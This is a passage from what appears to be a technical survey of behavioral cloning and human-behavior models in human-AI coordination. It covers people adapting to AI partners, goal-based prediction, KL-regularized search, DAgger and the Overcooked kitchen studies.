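Sagheb and colleagues measured learning of this kind over repeated encounters. People shared a simulated road with a self-driving car that tried to slow them down. The car chose its actions using a model in which drivers always respond in whatever way earns them the most points, and it treated every encounter as the first. Each person met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout.

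The 45 online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. By the end they passed significantly more often on the highway and at the intersection, but not at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at the start. Another ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and by their last encounters they got significantly further along the road in all three settings. Sagheb and colleagues had participants practice without the car until they reached expert-level scores, which makes it less likely that these ten simply became better drivers.

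A clone with no memory of earlier encounters would fail in the same way as the car's model of people, which was not a clone. If it were fitted to first encounters, it would predict too much yielding in later ones. If it were fitted to all encounters, it would predict too little yielding at the start and too much at the end. The drivers were playing for points in a simulator, so they may have tested the car's limits sooner than they would on a real road.

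In later experiments with 11 people and a drone, and with 20 drivers, robots that accounted for changes in people's strategies kept their influence better over more than 25 encounters. This shows that modeling adaptation helps robots steer people, but not how accurately the models predicted individual actions.

People's behavior can also drift while the overall result stays the same. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), a paper on software for such experiments, describes a copy of the Cramped Room kitchen in which 23 people each played 20 games with the same AI partner. The number of soups per game showed no significant trend, but people delivered a growing share of the soups and left more of the onion work to the AI. The AI's policy was fixed, so the change must have started with the people. Carroll and colleagues also saw people adapt in their kitchen study.

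The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found only seven works on people and AI adapting to each other, and hardly any that measured whether this adaptation improves their joint results over time.

### People who want something different

A person can also respond differently because her goal has changed, even if she has learned nothing about her partner. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) studied this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. The researchers told some participants that their answers would train an AI to make proposals.

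Those participants gave up money to teach the AI to make fair offers, even when they could not benefit from the training. The result held across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to WashU, the researchers' university. Participants kept up the new behavior when they later played again, knowing they were no longer training anything.

A clone that receives only the offer as input would make the same predictions for both groups. This is a particular problem for behavioral cloning, because people may behave differently if they know that engineers are recording them to train a clone. The recordings would then show the behavior people want the machine to learn, and the clone would predict that behavior for people who have no such aim.

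The participants' goals may not have changed. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought about future consequences. Their continued rejection of unfair offers also looks more like a habit than a goal, since it no longer taught the AI anything. We would predict the same behavior the next day from a habit as from a changed goal, but the predictions would differ if the AI began making fair offers or if rejecting became more expensive.

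### Being told that the partner is an AI

Telling people that their partner is an AI can change how they behave before it has done anything. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, reports a recurrent finding that people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial, which it calls the machine penalty. In a 2019 experiment it cites, a bot played cooperatively, but people cooperated less with it once they knew it was a bot. The review concludes that responding to a partner's actions is separate from feeling obliged to return a favor.

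Subtracting a fixed penalty from a clone's predictions can't correct them, because the effect varies with the people and the setting. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares one-shot games played by 600 people in Japan and 604 in the United States. The Americans cooperated less with an AI than with a human, while the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, an experiment with 1,152 people, language-model partners could talk with participants before the game. Partners with a fair persona got about as much cooperation as humans did, but selfish and consistently cooperative partners did not.

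The effect can also reverse. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When partners could exchange messages throughout the game, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with an AI than with another human. The AI and human partners may have behaved differently, so the result may not be due only to the AI label.

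The most common strategies also differed. With a human partner, 40% of participants played tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. With the AI, nobody was classified as playing tit-for-tat, and 40% cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% with a human. The two strategies produce the same actions as long as the partner cooperates, and cooperation was so high that the data do not separate them cleanly. A clone fitted to games between people could therefore predict most actions toward an AI correctly and still be wrong about what people do when the AI defects.

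In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) varied a bot's label and its behavior separately. Three people and the bot played ten rounds of a game in which each player receives 100 tokens and decides how many to put in a shared fund. The researchers called the bot a human in some groups and an AI in others. Under each label, they programmed it to give everything, give nothing, or match the previous round's average.

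Among 236 participants, any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens. The researchers added this test after registering their plan, but the result contradicted their prediction that the AI label would lower cooperation. They stress that participants saw only the group's total, so nobody could tell what the bot had given. The differences between the three bot strategies were also small. The finding may not apply to the two-cook kitchen, where each player sees everything the other does.

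### Data that would tell the changes apart

If a driver gradually stops yielding to a self-driving car, she may have learned that it brakes, started to enjoy beating it, or realized that nobody is at the wheel. Recordings of her encounters fit all three explanations. The table shows what an experimenter could change to distinguish them.

| What may have changed | What to vary at random | What to keep the same | Expected result |
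|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the partner's habits | The machine's policy, switched partway without notice | Label, instructions and payoffs | Behavior shifts over several encounters after the switch |
| The person's goal | What she believes her choices are for | The partner's label and behavior | Behavior differs even where the partner's next move is certain |
| Reaction to the label | Whether she hears "human" or "AI" | The partner's actual behavior | Behavior differs at the first action |

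The first row requires repeated encounters with the same partner. *CooT* (2025) had 36 people play Overcooked for eight consecutive rounds with each of four agents, to test whether an AI could adapt to people. A similar design could also show whether people's responses change from round to round, but the agents would need to keep fixed policies, since otherwise it is hard to tell who is adapting to whom.

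The changes can also interact. Someone who hears "AI" may expect a rigid partner and need fewer encounters to conclude that it always brakes. To measure this, researchers would need to vary both the label and the machine's policy, as Mutzner and colleagues did, but in a setting where people can see what the machine does. They would also need to check whether people believe the label. In Mutzner and colleagues' study, 18.6% of participants said they had at some point doubted the description of their group, although excluding them did not change the main findings.

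Such experiments need many more people than most clones learn from. If each person chooses once, a researcher needs roughly 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-percentage-point difference in a choice that people make about half the time. The kitchen clones learned from at most 16 people per layout.

Using the same people in several conditions would save money, but their earlier experience may carry over, as it did when Treiman and colleagues' participants kept rejecting unfair offers. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* cites experiments in which people who dealt with an unfair algorithm were less willing to punish an unfair human afterwards. So people recorded on their own after a month with a machine may act differently from people who have never used one, even if the machine is switched off during both recordings.

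## Adding planning, prior knowledge or new data to a clone

Experiments that vary a machine's behavior can take hundreds of people, so researchers often try to improve a clone with what they already have. They may know what people doing a task want to achieve, or have a simulator in which a program can look ahead. They can also train the clone on its own rollouts, or ask the people it imitates new questions. All of these methods correct some errors, but they leave others and can add new ones.

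### Search that stays close to the clone

A chess player usually won't make a tempting capture if she sees that it loses her queen two moves later. A clone can learn to predict this only from examples, whereas a search program can discover the loss by trying continuations. But a search program that looks only for the best move picks many moves that people don't play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) combines cloning with search in a family of methods known as piKL.

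Let $c(a)$ be the clone's probability for action $a$ in the present situation, and $Q(a)$ the search program's estimate of how well things will go after $a$. The new probabilities $p(a)$ are the ones that maximize

$$\sum_a p(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{c(a)}.$$

The first sum is the expected value. The second is the KL divergence of $p$ from the clone, which is zero if the two agree on every action and grows as they differ more. The number $\lambda$ sets how large the penalty is for departing from the clone.

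To find the maximum, define

$$p^*(a) = \frac{c(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b c(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $Q(a) = \lambda\log\frac{p^*(a)}{c(a)} + \lambda\log Z$. If we substitute this for $Q(a)$ in the objective, the clone's probabilities cancel and leave

$$\lambda\log Z \;-\; \lambda\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p^*(a)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The second is $-\lambda$ times the KL divergence of $p$ from $p^*$, which is zero when $p = p^*$ and positive otherwise. The best choice is therefore $p^*$, which gives each action a probability proportional to $c(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$.

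Suppose a clone gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, their values are 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is 1. The weights are $0.7 \times 1 = 0.70$ and $0.3 \times 2.718 = 0.82$, so the new probabilities are 0.46 and 0.54. With $\lambda = 10$, they would be 0.68 and 0.32, close to the clone's original probabilities. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the better action would have a probability above 0.999.

The formula multiplies the clone's probabilities, so an action with zero probability stays at zero however good it is, but a small probability can grow a lot. For example, if a clone gives a game-saving play a probability of only 0.001, and the play is worth 1 more than the alternative, then with $\lambda = 0.1$ its probability rises to 0.96. Search could therefore restore some of the rare but valuable behavior that small clones lose.

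The formula can also make a correct prediction wrong, because it moves probability toward better actions whether or not people find them. If 40% of beginners play a losing capture and the clone predicts exactly that, then with $\lambda = 1$ and values of 0 for the capture and 1 for every other move, the predicted share falls to about 20%.

### Prediction gains in chess, Go and Diplomacy

In chess, Jacob and colleagues added search to three of the original Maia clones. In Go, they used their own clone, fitted to about 73,000 professional games. The search algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, explored 50 lines of play before each move, using the clone to choose which lines to explore. It approximately solves the problem above with $p$ and $c$ swapped in the penalty, so the formula describes it only loosely. The table shows the share of human moves matched.

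| Players predicted | Clone alone | Search, best setting | Search, weakest pull toward the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Search improved predictions most for strong chess players and hardly at all for weak ones, which fits the idea that strong players plan further ahead. The gain of 0.2 points for players rated 1100 is barely larger than the margin of error, and choosing the best of five settings inflates it slightly. Search made every prediction worse when it was tied too weakly to the clone. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search harmed Maia's accuracy, and Jacob and colleagues attributed the difference to the range of settings.

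The gains in playing strength were much larger. Some settings beat the plain clone in more than 90% of games while still predicting people's moves better. Playing strength matters for a rollout because the strongest Maia plays well below the level of the people it imitates, so games simulated with it would contain too many weak moves. Search barely improved the accuracy of Allie, a later clone, so better networks may already capture most of what a short search can add.

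Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move at the same time, sometimes cooperating and sometimes competing. Jacob and colleagues used a version without conversation and let the search program choose among up to 30 moves that the clone considered likely for each player. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the program scored 1.4 times as much as the clone against copies of the clone, but it did not clearly predict people better, matching human moves about as often as the clone did. Two agents that had learned by playing against themselves matched only 29.1% and 37.8% of human moves, so an agent that plays well still needs human data to predict people well.

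### The Hanabi method of 2022

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a partner for human Hanabi players in three steps, starting from a clone trained on about 240,000 games from the website BoardGameArena. The clone matched 63.6% of human actions.

The first step is to make better simulated people. A search program guesses which cards a player might be holding, simulates the rest of the game after each legal action, and uses the average score for each action as $Q(a)$ in the formula above. Hu and colleagues generated 250,000 games this way with $\lambda$ around 1, 2, 5 or 10, then trained a new clone on them, with the level of $\lambda$ as an input representing skill. Generating the games took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors.

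In the second step, an AI partner learns by trial and error to play with this new clone, while a similar penalty discourages moves that people would rarely make. Finally, the partner searches again during real games to catch serious mistakes in situations that didn't come up in training.

A machine that learns beside a clone may invent signals that no person has ever used, and nothing in the recordings determines how people would respond to them. Hu and colleagues used the penalty in the second step to keep the machine near actions for which the clone has data, rather than trying to predict those responses. This also keeps the density ratio down, but it doesn't help a designer whose machine has to do something new.

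The improved clone probably plays too well to be a good model of typical players. The recorded human games averaged 15.88 points out of 25. The original clone scored 19.72 with a copy of itself, partly because it always took its top-ranked action and so avoided some of people's random mistakes. The new clone scored between 21.81 and 22.66, depending on $\lambda$, so even its weakest setting scored far above the human average. Jacob and colleagues found that this kind of search predicts human moves in Hanabi at least as well as plain cloning, but a model can predict individual moves well and still finish with scores that few people reach.

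Fifty-six people of mixed ability each played with the new partner and with a baseline trained with the plain clone as its partner. They averaged 17.18 points with the new partner and 16.73 with the baseline, a difference well within the margin of error. In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.23 points with the new partner and 21.21 with the baseline ($p = 0.097$), and got a perfect score in 31.9% and 22.5% of games ($p = 0.058$). These results lean toward the new method but are not conclusive. Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test the three steps separately, so the better human model may not be responsible for any of the advantage.

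### Predicting from a goal

If the clone in the piKL formula gives every action the same probability, the formula reduces to $p(a) \propto e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$. This is Boltzmann rationality, a standard model in which people choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one. It requires only a goal from which to calculate the values $Q(a)$, not recordings of people doing the task.

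A goal can guide prediction where there are no data because it gives a value to outcomes that nobody has recorded. For example, no demonstration shows what the cook does when the machine starts leaving onions on a counter. But if she wants to serve soup and the counter is two steps away while the onion dispenser is six, a goal-based model predicts she will take an onion from the counter. The prediction comes from the kitchen's layout and an assumption about what she wants. It will be wrong if she doesn't notice the onions, or if she cares about keeping the counter clear.

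Boltzmann rationality doesn't account for people's habits. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates this with a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. The Boltzmann model still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each deviation from the best route as an independent random error.

Laidlaw and Dragan therefore apply the same idea to whole policies instead of single courses of action:

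$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is now the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, and $\beta$ plays the part of $1/\lambda$. Each observed action then shifts probability toward policies that would have produced it.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, a walker takes her usual route on 90% of days and each of two other routes on 5%. Before we observe her, the probabilities that her usual route is A, B or C are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so the chance that she takes A tomorrow is 0.22. After she takes A once, the probability that it is her usual route rises to 0.82, and the chance that she takes it the next day rises to 0.75. After four such days, that chance is almost exactly 0.90. A Boltzmann model that started at 0.22 would still give 0.22 after those four days.

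There are too many real policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network that produces a different policy for each set of random numbers it receives. They simulated thousands of games with these policies and fitted a second network to predict the next action from everything that had happened so far in the game. This second network is a kind of clone, fitted to simulated people.

They tested it on the human games that Carroll and colleagues had recorded in three kitchen layouts. It predicted people's actions nearly as well as a clone fitted to human games, while plain Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing. This is impressive for a model that had no data on human play before each game began. If the clone received only the present state, as Carroll and colleagues' did, the new model had an advantage because it could use up to three minutes of the player's earlier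 actions. The model also treats a person's policy as fixed throughout the game, so it can infer that a cook always goes left but cannot represent a cook who gradually stops yielding to the machine.

### Starting a clone from optimal play

Goals can also help before cloning begins. A neural network normally starts with random weights, so it has to learn even basic facts, such as that onions go in pots, from human recordings. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) first trained a network to cook well through self-play in randomly generated kitchens. They then started cloning from its weights, so the network only had to learn from the human data how people differ from a good player.

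The "human" was a simulated player with some parameters fitted to real data, and the training set was 20 games, each in a different kitchen. An ordinary clone with the same network served no soups in five test kitchens when it played with a copy of itself. The clones that started from optimal play scored much closer to the simulated human, even though all the clones had almost the same log loss.

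The ordinary clone reached its low loss mostly by giving too much probability to waiting, which people do on about 55% of timesteps in this fast-moving game. In a rollout, it eventually got stuck. Two imperfect clones can therefore have equal losses but make very different mistakes.

The clone that gets soups made is better for predicting whether a pot would have been full. But it may inherit too much skill from the network that learned through self-play. That network never waited, and 20 games may correct this in familiar kitchens while leaving the simulated cook too quick and efficient elsewhere. The researchers used a simulated human, so they could compare their clones with a known answer, but the size of the benefit with real people still has to be measured.

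### Drivers with a goal and drivers as a black box

A driving simulation shows how a goal can help predict human actions when a machine does something the recordings don't cover. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) placed a robot car in the middle lane behind two trucks that blocked the middle and right lanes, with a simulated human driver approaching from behind. The robot's best move was to merge into the left lane ahead of the human, which would work only if the human slowed down to make room.

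One model of the driver was a black-box neural network that, much like a clone, predicted the driver's actions from the situation and the robot's plan. The other was a theory-of-mind model, which assumed that the driver was pursuing a goal. The goal was a weighted sum of objectives such as making progress, staying in lane and avoiding other cars, and the researchers estimated the weights from data.

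Both models first learned from a human driving alone, and their predictions were very similar except in how they changed with the robot's plan. The black-box model predicted that the driver would do practically the same thing whatever the robot did, since its data contained no evidence to the contrary. The robot that used it therefore waited for the human to pass. The theory-of-mind model predicted that the driver would slow down to avoid a collision, so its robot merged in front from the start.

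Neither model could have learned this from the recordings of people driving alone, because they contained no other car to avoid. The prediction came from the researchers' assumption that drivers care about collisions and from a starting weight that training left above zero. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that with a different starting point and no data on people reacting to the robot, the theory-of-mind model would have looked just like the black box.

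The researchers then gave the models recordings of the human near a robot that held a constant speed. The human reacted mildly in these recordings, and the black box did not extrapolate to the stronger reaction that a merge would cause. Letting the robot drive and collect its own data didn't help either. Its model predicted no benefit from merging, so it never merged and never recorded how the human would respond. The black box matched the theory-of-mind model only when the researchers supplied data from a robot that already drove optimally, and it needed about ten times as much data.

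This was a best case for the theory-of-mind model, since the simulated driver chose actions exactly as the model assumed, including by reading the robot's plan in advance. The researchers then changed the driver, for example by adding blind spots or shortening how far ahead the driver planned. The "aggressive" driver had the opposite goal and wanted to stay ahead of the robot. The model overestimated how much this driver would slow down.

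A model with the wrong goal can make badly wrong predictions. Suppose yielding is worth 2 more than not yielding to a driver who wants to keep clear of the robot, and 2 less to one who wants to stay in front. With $\lambda = 1$, the Boltzmann formula gives yielding a probability of 0.88 for the first driver and 0.12 for the second. Predictions based on the wrong goal would have the same confidence as those based on the right one, and nobody would notice the error without recordings of merges.

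In Swamy and colleagues' test, the wrong prediction helped the robot earn more reward in the long run. The robot planned only a few steps ahead, and an accurate prediction would have made it hold back, while the wrong one led it to merge. The researchers point out that better predictions do not always produce better plans. A robot's reward is therefore poor evidence of how well its model predicts people, for the same reason that collision counts are.

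### Eight human models side by side

The methods so far rely on different mixtures of goals and recordings. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them on real people. It studies an AI assistant that helps a person build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, where only the person can see the blueprint. Training the assistant required a model of the person.

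They recorded five people in 18 building sessions. The person built alone in half of the sessions and had help from an experienced player in the other half. The researchers fitted one clone to the solo sessions, one to the assisted sessions and one to both, then added piKL search to each. Two other models used no human data and learned to build the house as well as possible, one by trial and error with an algorithm called PPO and one with AlphaZero, which adds search. The table leaves out two of the piKL models, which had slightly higher losses than the one shown.

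| Human model | Log loss, people alone | Log loss, people with helper | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only, PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| Goal only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Clone, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
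| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

The PPO model, which used only the goal, predicted people's actions worse than uniform guessing would have. Its log loss was 12.23, while giving each of the game's slightly more than 20,000 possible actions the same probability would have produced a log loss of about 10. A good builder can place the blocks in many equally good orders, so a model that becomes confident about one of them will usually be wrong about the order a person chose.

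The clone fitted to all sessions predicted the next action best, as measured by log loss, but it built far too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that small errors accumulated. The model with search predicted single actions somewhat less well but built at almost exactly the human pace. It predicted that a person would have finished 44% of the house alone in five minutes, close to the true figure of 42%, while the clone without search predicted 17%.

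The matching pace is a weaker test than it looks because the search strength is adjustable, and a different setting would have changed the pace. The simulated builder could also match a person's pace while putting blocks in different places or at different times.

The same table shows how well a clone fitted to people working alone predicts people working with a helper. On assisted sessions, the solo clone had a loss of 2.15, compared with 2.06 for the clone fitted to assisted sessions, so it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability about 9% lower. Fitting one clone to both kinds of session worked better than either, probably because it doubled a very small dataset. The small gap between the solo and assisted clones is encouraging, but the helper was a human trying to be useful. Most building actions also depend on the blueprint rather than the helper, so the average loss may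 hide larger errors on the actions that do depend on the helper, as in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

Search raised the loss by 0.09 for people building alone and by 0.21 for people with a helper. Planning realistically may be harder when someone else is changing the same building, though with five people the difference could be chance.

### Training on the clone's own rollouts

Another way to reduce accumulating errors is to train the clone on situations that its own actions lead to, but no recording shows what a person did in those situations. In *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024) solve this for traffic by keeping the clone's rollout close enough to the recorded path that the path can still serve as the training target.

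One method starts with SMART, a traffic model that picks each vehicle's next short movement from a fixed list. Suppose a recorded driver turned sharply left, but the model's two most likely movements are going straight and turning gently left. In an ordinary rollout, the simulated vehicle might go straight. Half a block later, the recorded path would be around the corner, and training the model to return to it would teach it to drive across the sidewalk.

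The new method, CAT-K, instead takes the $K$ most likely movements and chooses the one that ends closest to the recorded position. With $K = 2$, the vehicle makes the gentle left. The training target for that step is the movement in the entire list that would have ended closest, here the sharp left. The next step starts where the gentle turn left the vehicle, slightly wide of the recorded path, and its target is the movement that best brings the vehicle back toward that path. Training with the usual cross-entropy loss then raises the probability of these targets.

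The rollout follows the model's first choice if $K$ is 1 and the recording if $K$ covers the whole list, in which case the method reduces to ordinary cloning. Adding random disturbances to the recorded paths had brought little benefit in earlier models, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because such disturbances don't reflect the errors the model actually makes.

After this training, a version of SMART with 7 million parameters outperformed one with 102 million and took first place in the Waymo competition. The same training cut collisions by 25.7% and time off the road by 33.9% when applied to a program that plans the self-driving car's own path.

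The targets are still guesses about what people would do. A driver who has drifted half a meter to the right may be happy there, but the model learns that drivers return to one particular line. Every vehicle in the rollout stays close to what it did in the recording, so the training also contains no examples of people responding to a car that does something else. In ReactSim-Bench, the fine-tuned model reacted no better than plain SMART.

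### Asking people again with DAgger

The direct solution is to ask a person what to do in the situations where the clone ends up. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Fit a clone to the recorded demonstrations.
2. Run the clone and save the situations it reaches. In early rounds, the demonstrator can take over at randomly chosen steps.
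3. Ask the demonstrator which action they would take in each saved situation.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far, and fit a new clone to the whole collection.
5. Repeat, with the demonstrator taking over less and less often, and keep the clone that does best in testing.

*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the policy that acts in round $t$ as

$$\pi_t = \beta_t\,\pi_H + (1-\beta_t)\,\hat\pi_t,$$

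where $\beta_t$ is the probability that the demonstrator acts at a given step. Only the demonstrator's answers become training targets, so the clone's mistakes supply new situations without becoming behavior to copy.

Suppose a kitchen clone sometimes carries an onion into a corner and stays there. The recordings never show a cook in that corner with an onion, so refitting the clone to them does not fix this. One round of DAgger adds several such moments to the data, labeled "turn around", and the next clone will probably leave the corner. It may then get stuck somewhere else, which will show up in the following round.

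After enough rounds, DAgger replaces the quadratic bound $T^2\epsilon$ with roughly $uT\epsilon$. In the new bound, $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the situations that the clones reach, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator then takes over. With an error rate of 0.001, $T = 400$ steps and $u = 3$, the bound falls from 160 steps to 1.2.

The guarantee holds because each round tests a clone on situations it has just produced and hasn't yet trained on. Over many rounds, the average error in these tests approaches that of the best single policy for all the collected situations. So at least one clone must do about that well in its own rollouts. If no available policy fits the collected situations well, for example because the input leaves out the history that people respond to, $\epsilon$ stays large and more questions won't reduce it.

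People can do this in practice. In one of Ross and colleagues' tests, a person supplied the steering for a racing game. It is much harder in traffic, where Zhang and colleagues consider it infeasible to question human drivers on the scale required. A driver looking at a saved scene also isn't under the same pressure as one in a moving car, and may report what she thinks she ought to do rather than what she would do.

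DAgger collects data only in situations that the current clone and machine reach, so it can also miss the ones that matter most to a designer. In Swamy and colleagues' simulation, the robot that gathered its own data learned nothing about merging because it never merged. Designers who want to know how people respond to a new machine action have to make the machine take that action during data collection.

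DAgger has a further problem when the question concerns a past that never happened. Suppose a machine has been cooking with someone for 200 timesteps, and its inaction baseline requires the state that would have followed if it had stood still all along. In the clone's rollout, the cook has given up on the soup and is standing by the counter. The next step in DAgger would be to ask the real cook what she does there. But she has just spent 200 timesteps with an active partner, so she doesn't have the memories or frustration of the cook in the rollout. She can only imagine being that cook and predict what she would do, and her prediction may be no more reliable than the clone's.

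Researchers could load the saved state into the game and let her play on from it, so that she acts instead of imagining what she would do. But she would start there without having played the earlier steps. Another cook could play all 200 timesteps beside a motionless machine, and many such games would provide good data on what people generally do in that position. That data would answer the interventional question, but not the counterfactual one about this particular cook.

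## Clones as stand-in humans in human-AI coordination research

An AI agent that learns a cooperative task by trial and error needs far more practice than people could give it. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which compared training methods in the two-cook kitchen, most agents practised for 30 million timesteps, or 75,000 games of 400 steps each. Researchers therefore often train or test agents with a human proxy, a model that stands in for people. Many of these proxies are clones, so a clone's errors can affect both what an agent learns and how good the agent appears to be.

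### Practice partners and test partners

During training, the agent learns whatever works with its practice partner. It is then paired with a test partner to measure how well it cooperates. If the same clone is used for both, the test score will be misleading. Suppose a clone always steps aside when a cook carrying a dish approaches, because the few people in its training games happened to do so. The agent may learn to walk straight at it. The agent would then score highly in a test with the same clone but collide with people who don't step aside.

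Carroll and colleagues fitted their practice clone and their test clone to separate halves of the recorded games. They chose each clone by hand from five candidates so that the test clone would score slightly higher than the practice clone, because clones usually play worse than the people they imitate.

Training the practice and test clones on separate data protects against quirks from a few particular games, but not against faults that both clones share. Both had the same limited input and no memory, and neither learned from very poor games. If an agent learns to rely on its practice clone reacting to the tenth collision exactly as it did to the first, testing with the other clone won't reveal the mistake. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the two clones are probably more like each other than like a real person.

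### The 2019 kitchen study

Carroll and colleagues expected agents trained only with other machines to do badly with people, although such agents had beaten human experts in competitive games. In a competitive game, if an agent plans for a perfect opponent, the opponent's mistakes can only help it. In their example, the agent chooses a path worth 3 points against a perfect opponent, and the opponent's mistake raises its score to 7. In their cooperative example, the agent chooses a path worth 8 points if its partner also chooses correctly, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst possible result.

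The study used two kitchens besides Cramped Room, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for different jobs. In Coordination Ring, the cooks must travel between opposite corners without blocking each other.

The researchers trained three main kinds of agent by trial and error:

- The self-play agent practised with copies of itself.
- The population-trained agent practised in a group of three, in which an altered copy of the best member regularly replaced the worst.
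- The clone-trained agent practised with the practice clone, after a start in self-play in most kitchens.

They also used the practice clone as an agent. Each agent then played 100 simulated games with the test clone in every kitchen. The researchers also trained a reference agent directly with the test clone to estimate the best score an agent could get with that partner.

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the test clone, where they struggled even to match the practice clone's score. The clone-trained agent scored much better, closer to the reference agent. The test clone's slow or clumsy play can't explain the whole difference, because the reference agent had the same partner.

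Some of the failures were easy to see. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot, so it waited there while its partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually kept to one direction of travel and repeatedly collided with their partner until the partner gave way. The clone-trained agent also kept to the shorter path when carrying a dish to a finished soup, but when carrying onions it tended to adapt to its partner's route.

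### Sixty people in the same kitchens

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with one of the three kinds of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the other two in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, the kind of agent significantly affected the score ($F(2,224)=6.49$, $p<.01$), and the clone-trained agent did better than both the self-play agent ($p=.01$) and the population-trained agent ($p<.01$).

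The clone-trained agent's advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is partly because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play and population-trained agents always carried soup out by the same route, even if someone was standing in it. People learned to keep out of the way, but the test clone could not, so the simulation made these agents look worse than they were with people. The clone-trained agent also never learned to take advantage of human adaptation, because its practice partner didn't adapt.

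The practice clone also predicted real people much less accurately than it predicted the test clone. It was an especially poor model of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so the agent trained with it was prepared for the wrong partner behavior there. Even so, it predicted people far better than the self-play agent did, and self-play training in effect assumes a partner like that agent.

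The simulation and the study with people didn't use exactly the same agents. Carroll and colleagues later improved the training settings and repeated the simulations, but not the human games. Some of the difference between the two sets of results may come from this change.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the main result suggests. The test treats each game as a separate observation, but one person's games probably resemble each other, which tends to make the $p$-values too small. The researchers also excluded 41 games. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early, and in many others the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With these games included, the overall result was $F(2,250)=4.10$, and the advantage over the self-play agent was no longer significant ($p=.06$). The paper also reports $p<.01$ for this overall result, but an $F$ of 4.10 corresponds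 to a $p$ of about .018.

Excluding these games makes sense in a study of teamwork, but they contain behavior that a clone trained on two people cooking together can't predict. The participants knew their partner was an AI, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that some were trying to find where it would fail. Anyone who wants to predict how people will react to a new machine would need to include such participants.

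### Human habits or just variety

A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so it leads its partner into more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that this variety, rather than the clone's resemblance to a person, made the clone-trained agent robust. They point out that population training should also make an agent more robust, yet the population-trained agent had the same problems. They also tested a planner, which works out a new plan from whatever situation it is in, and it too did badly with the test clone when it assumed a perfect partner.

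This reply is reasonable but incomplete. The population had only three members, all trained with each other, so it may have offered little variety. The planner could handle any arrangement of the kitchen but expected its partner to move as efficiently as possible. Its failure shows that a wrong model of the partner harms coordination, but leaves open whether a good model has to come from human data. A more direct test would train an agent with a partner that was as random as the clone but had different habits.

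Carroll and colleagues accept that practice in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and they suggest training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens. Jha and colleagues have since used self-play across many different kitchens to train an agent that cooperated effectively with people, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026).

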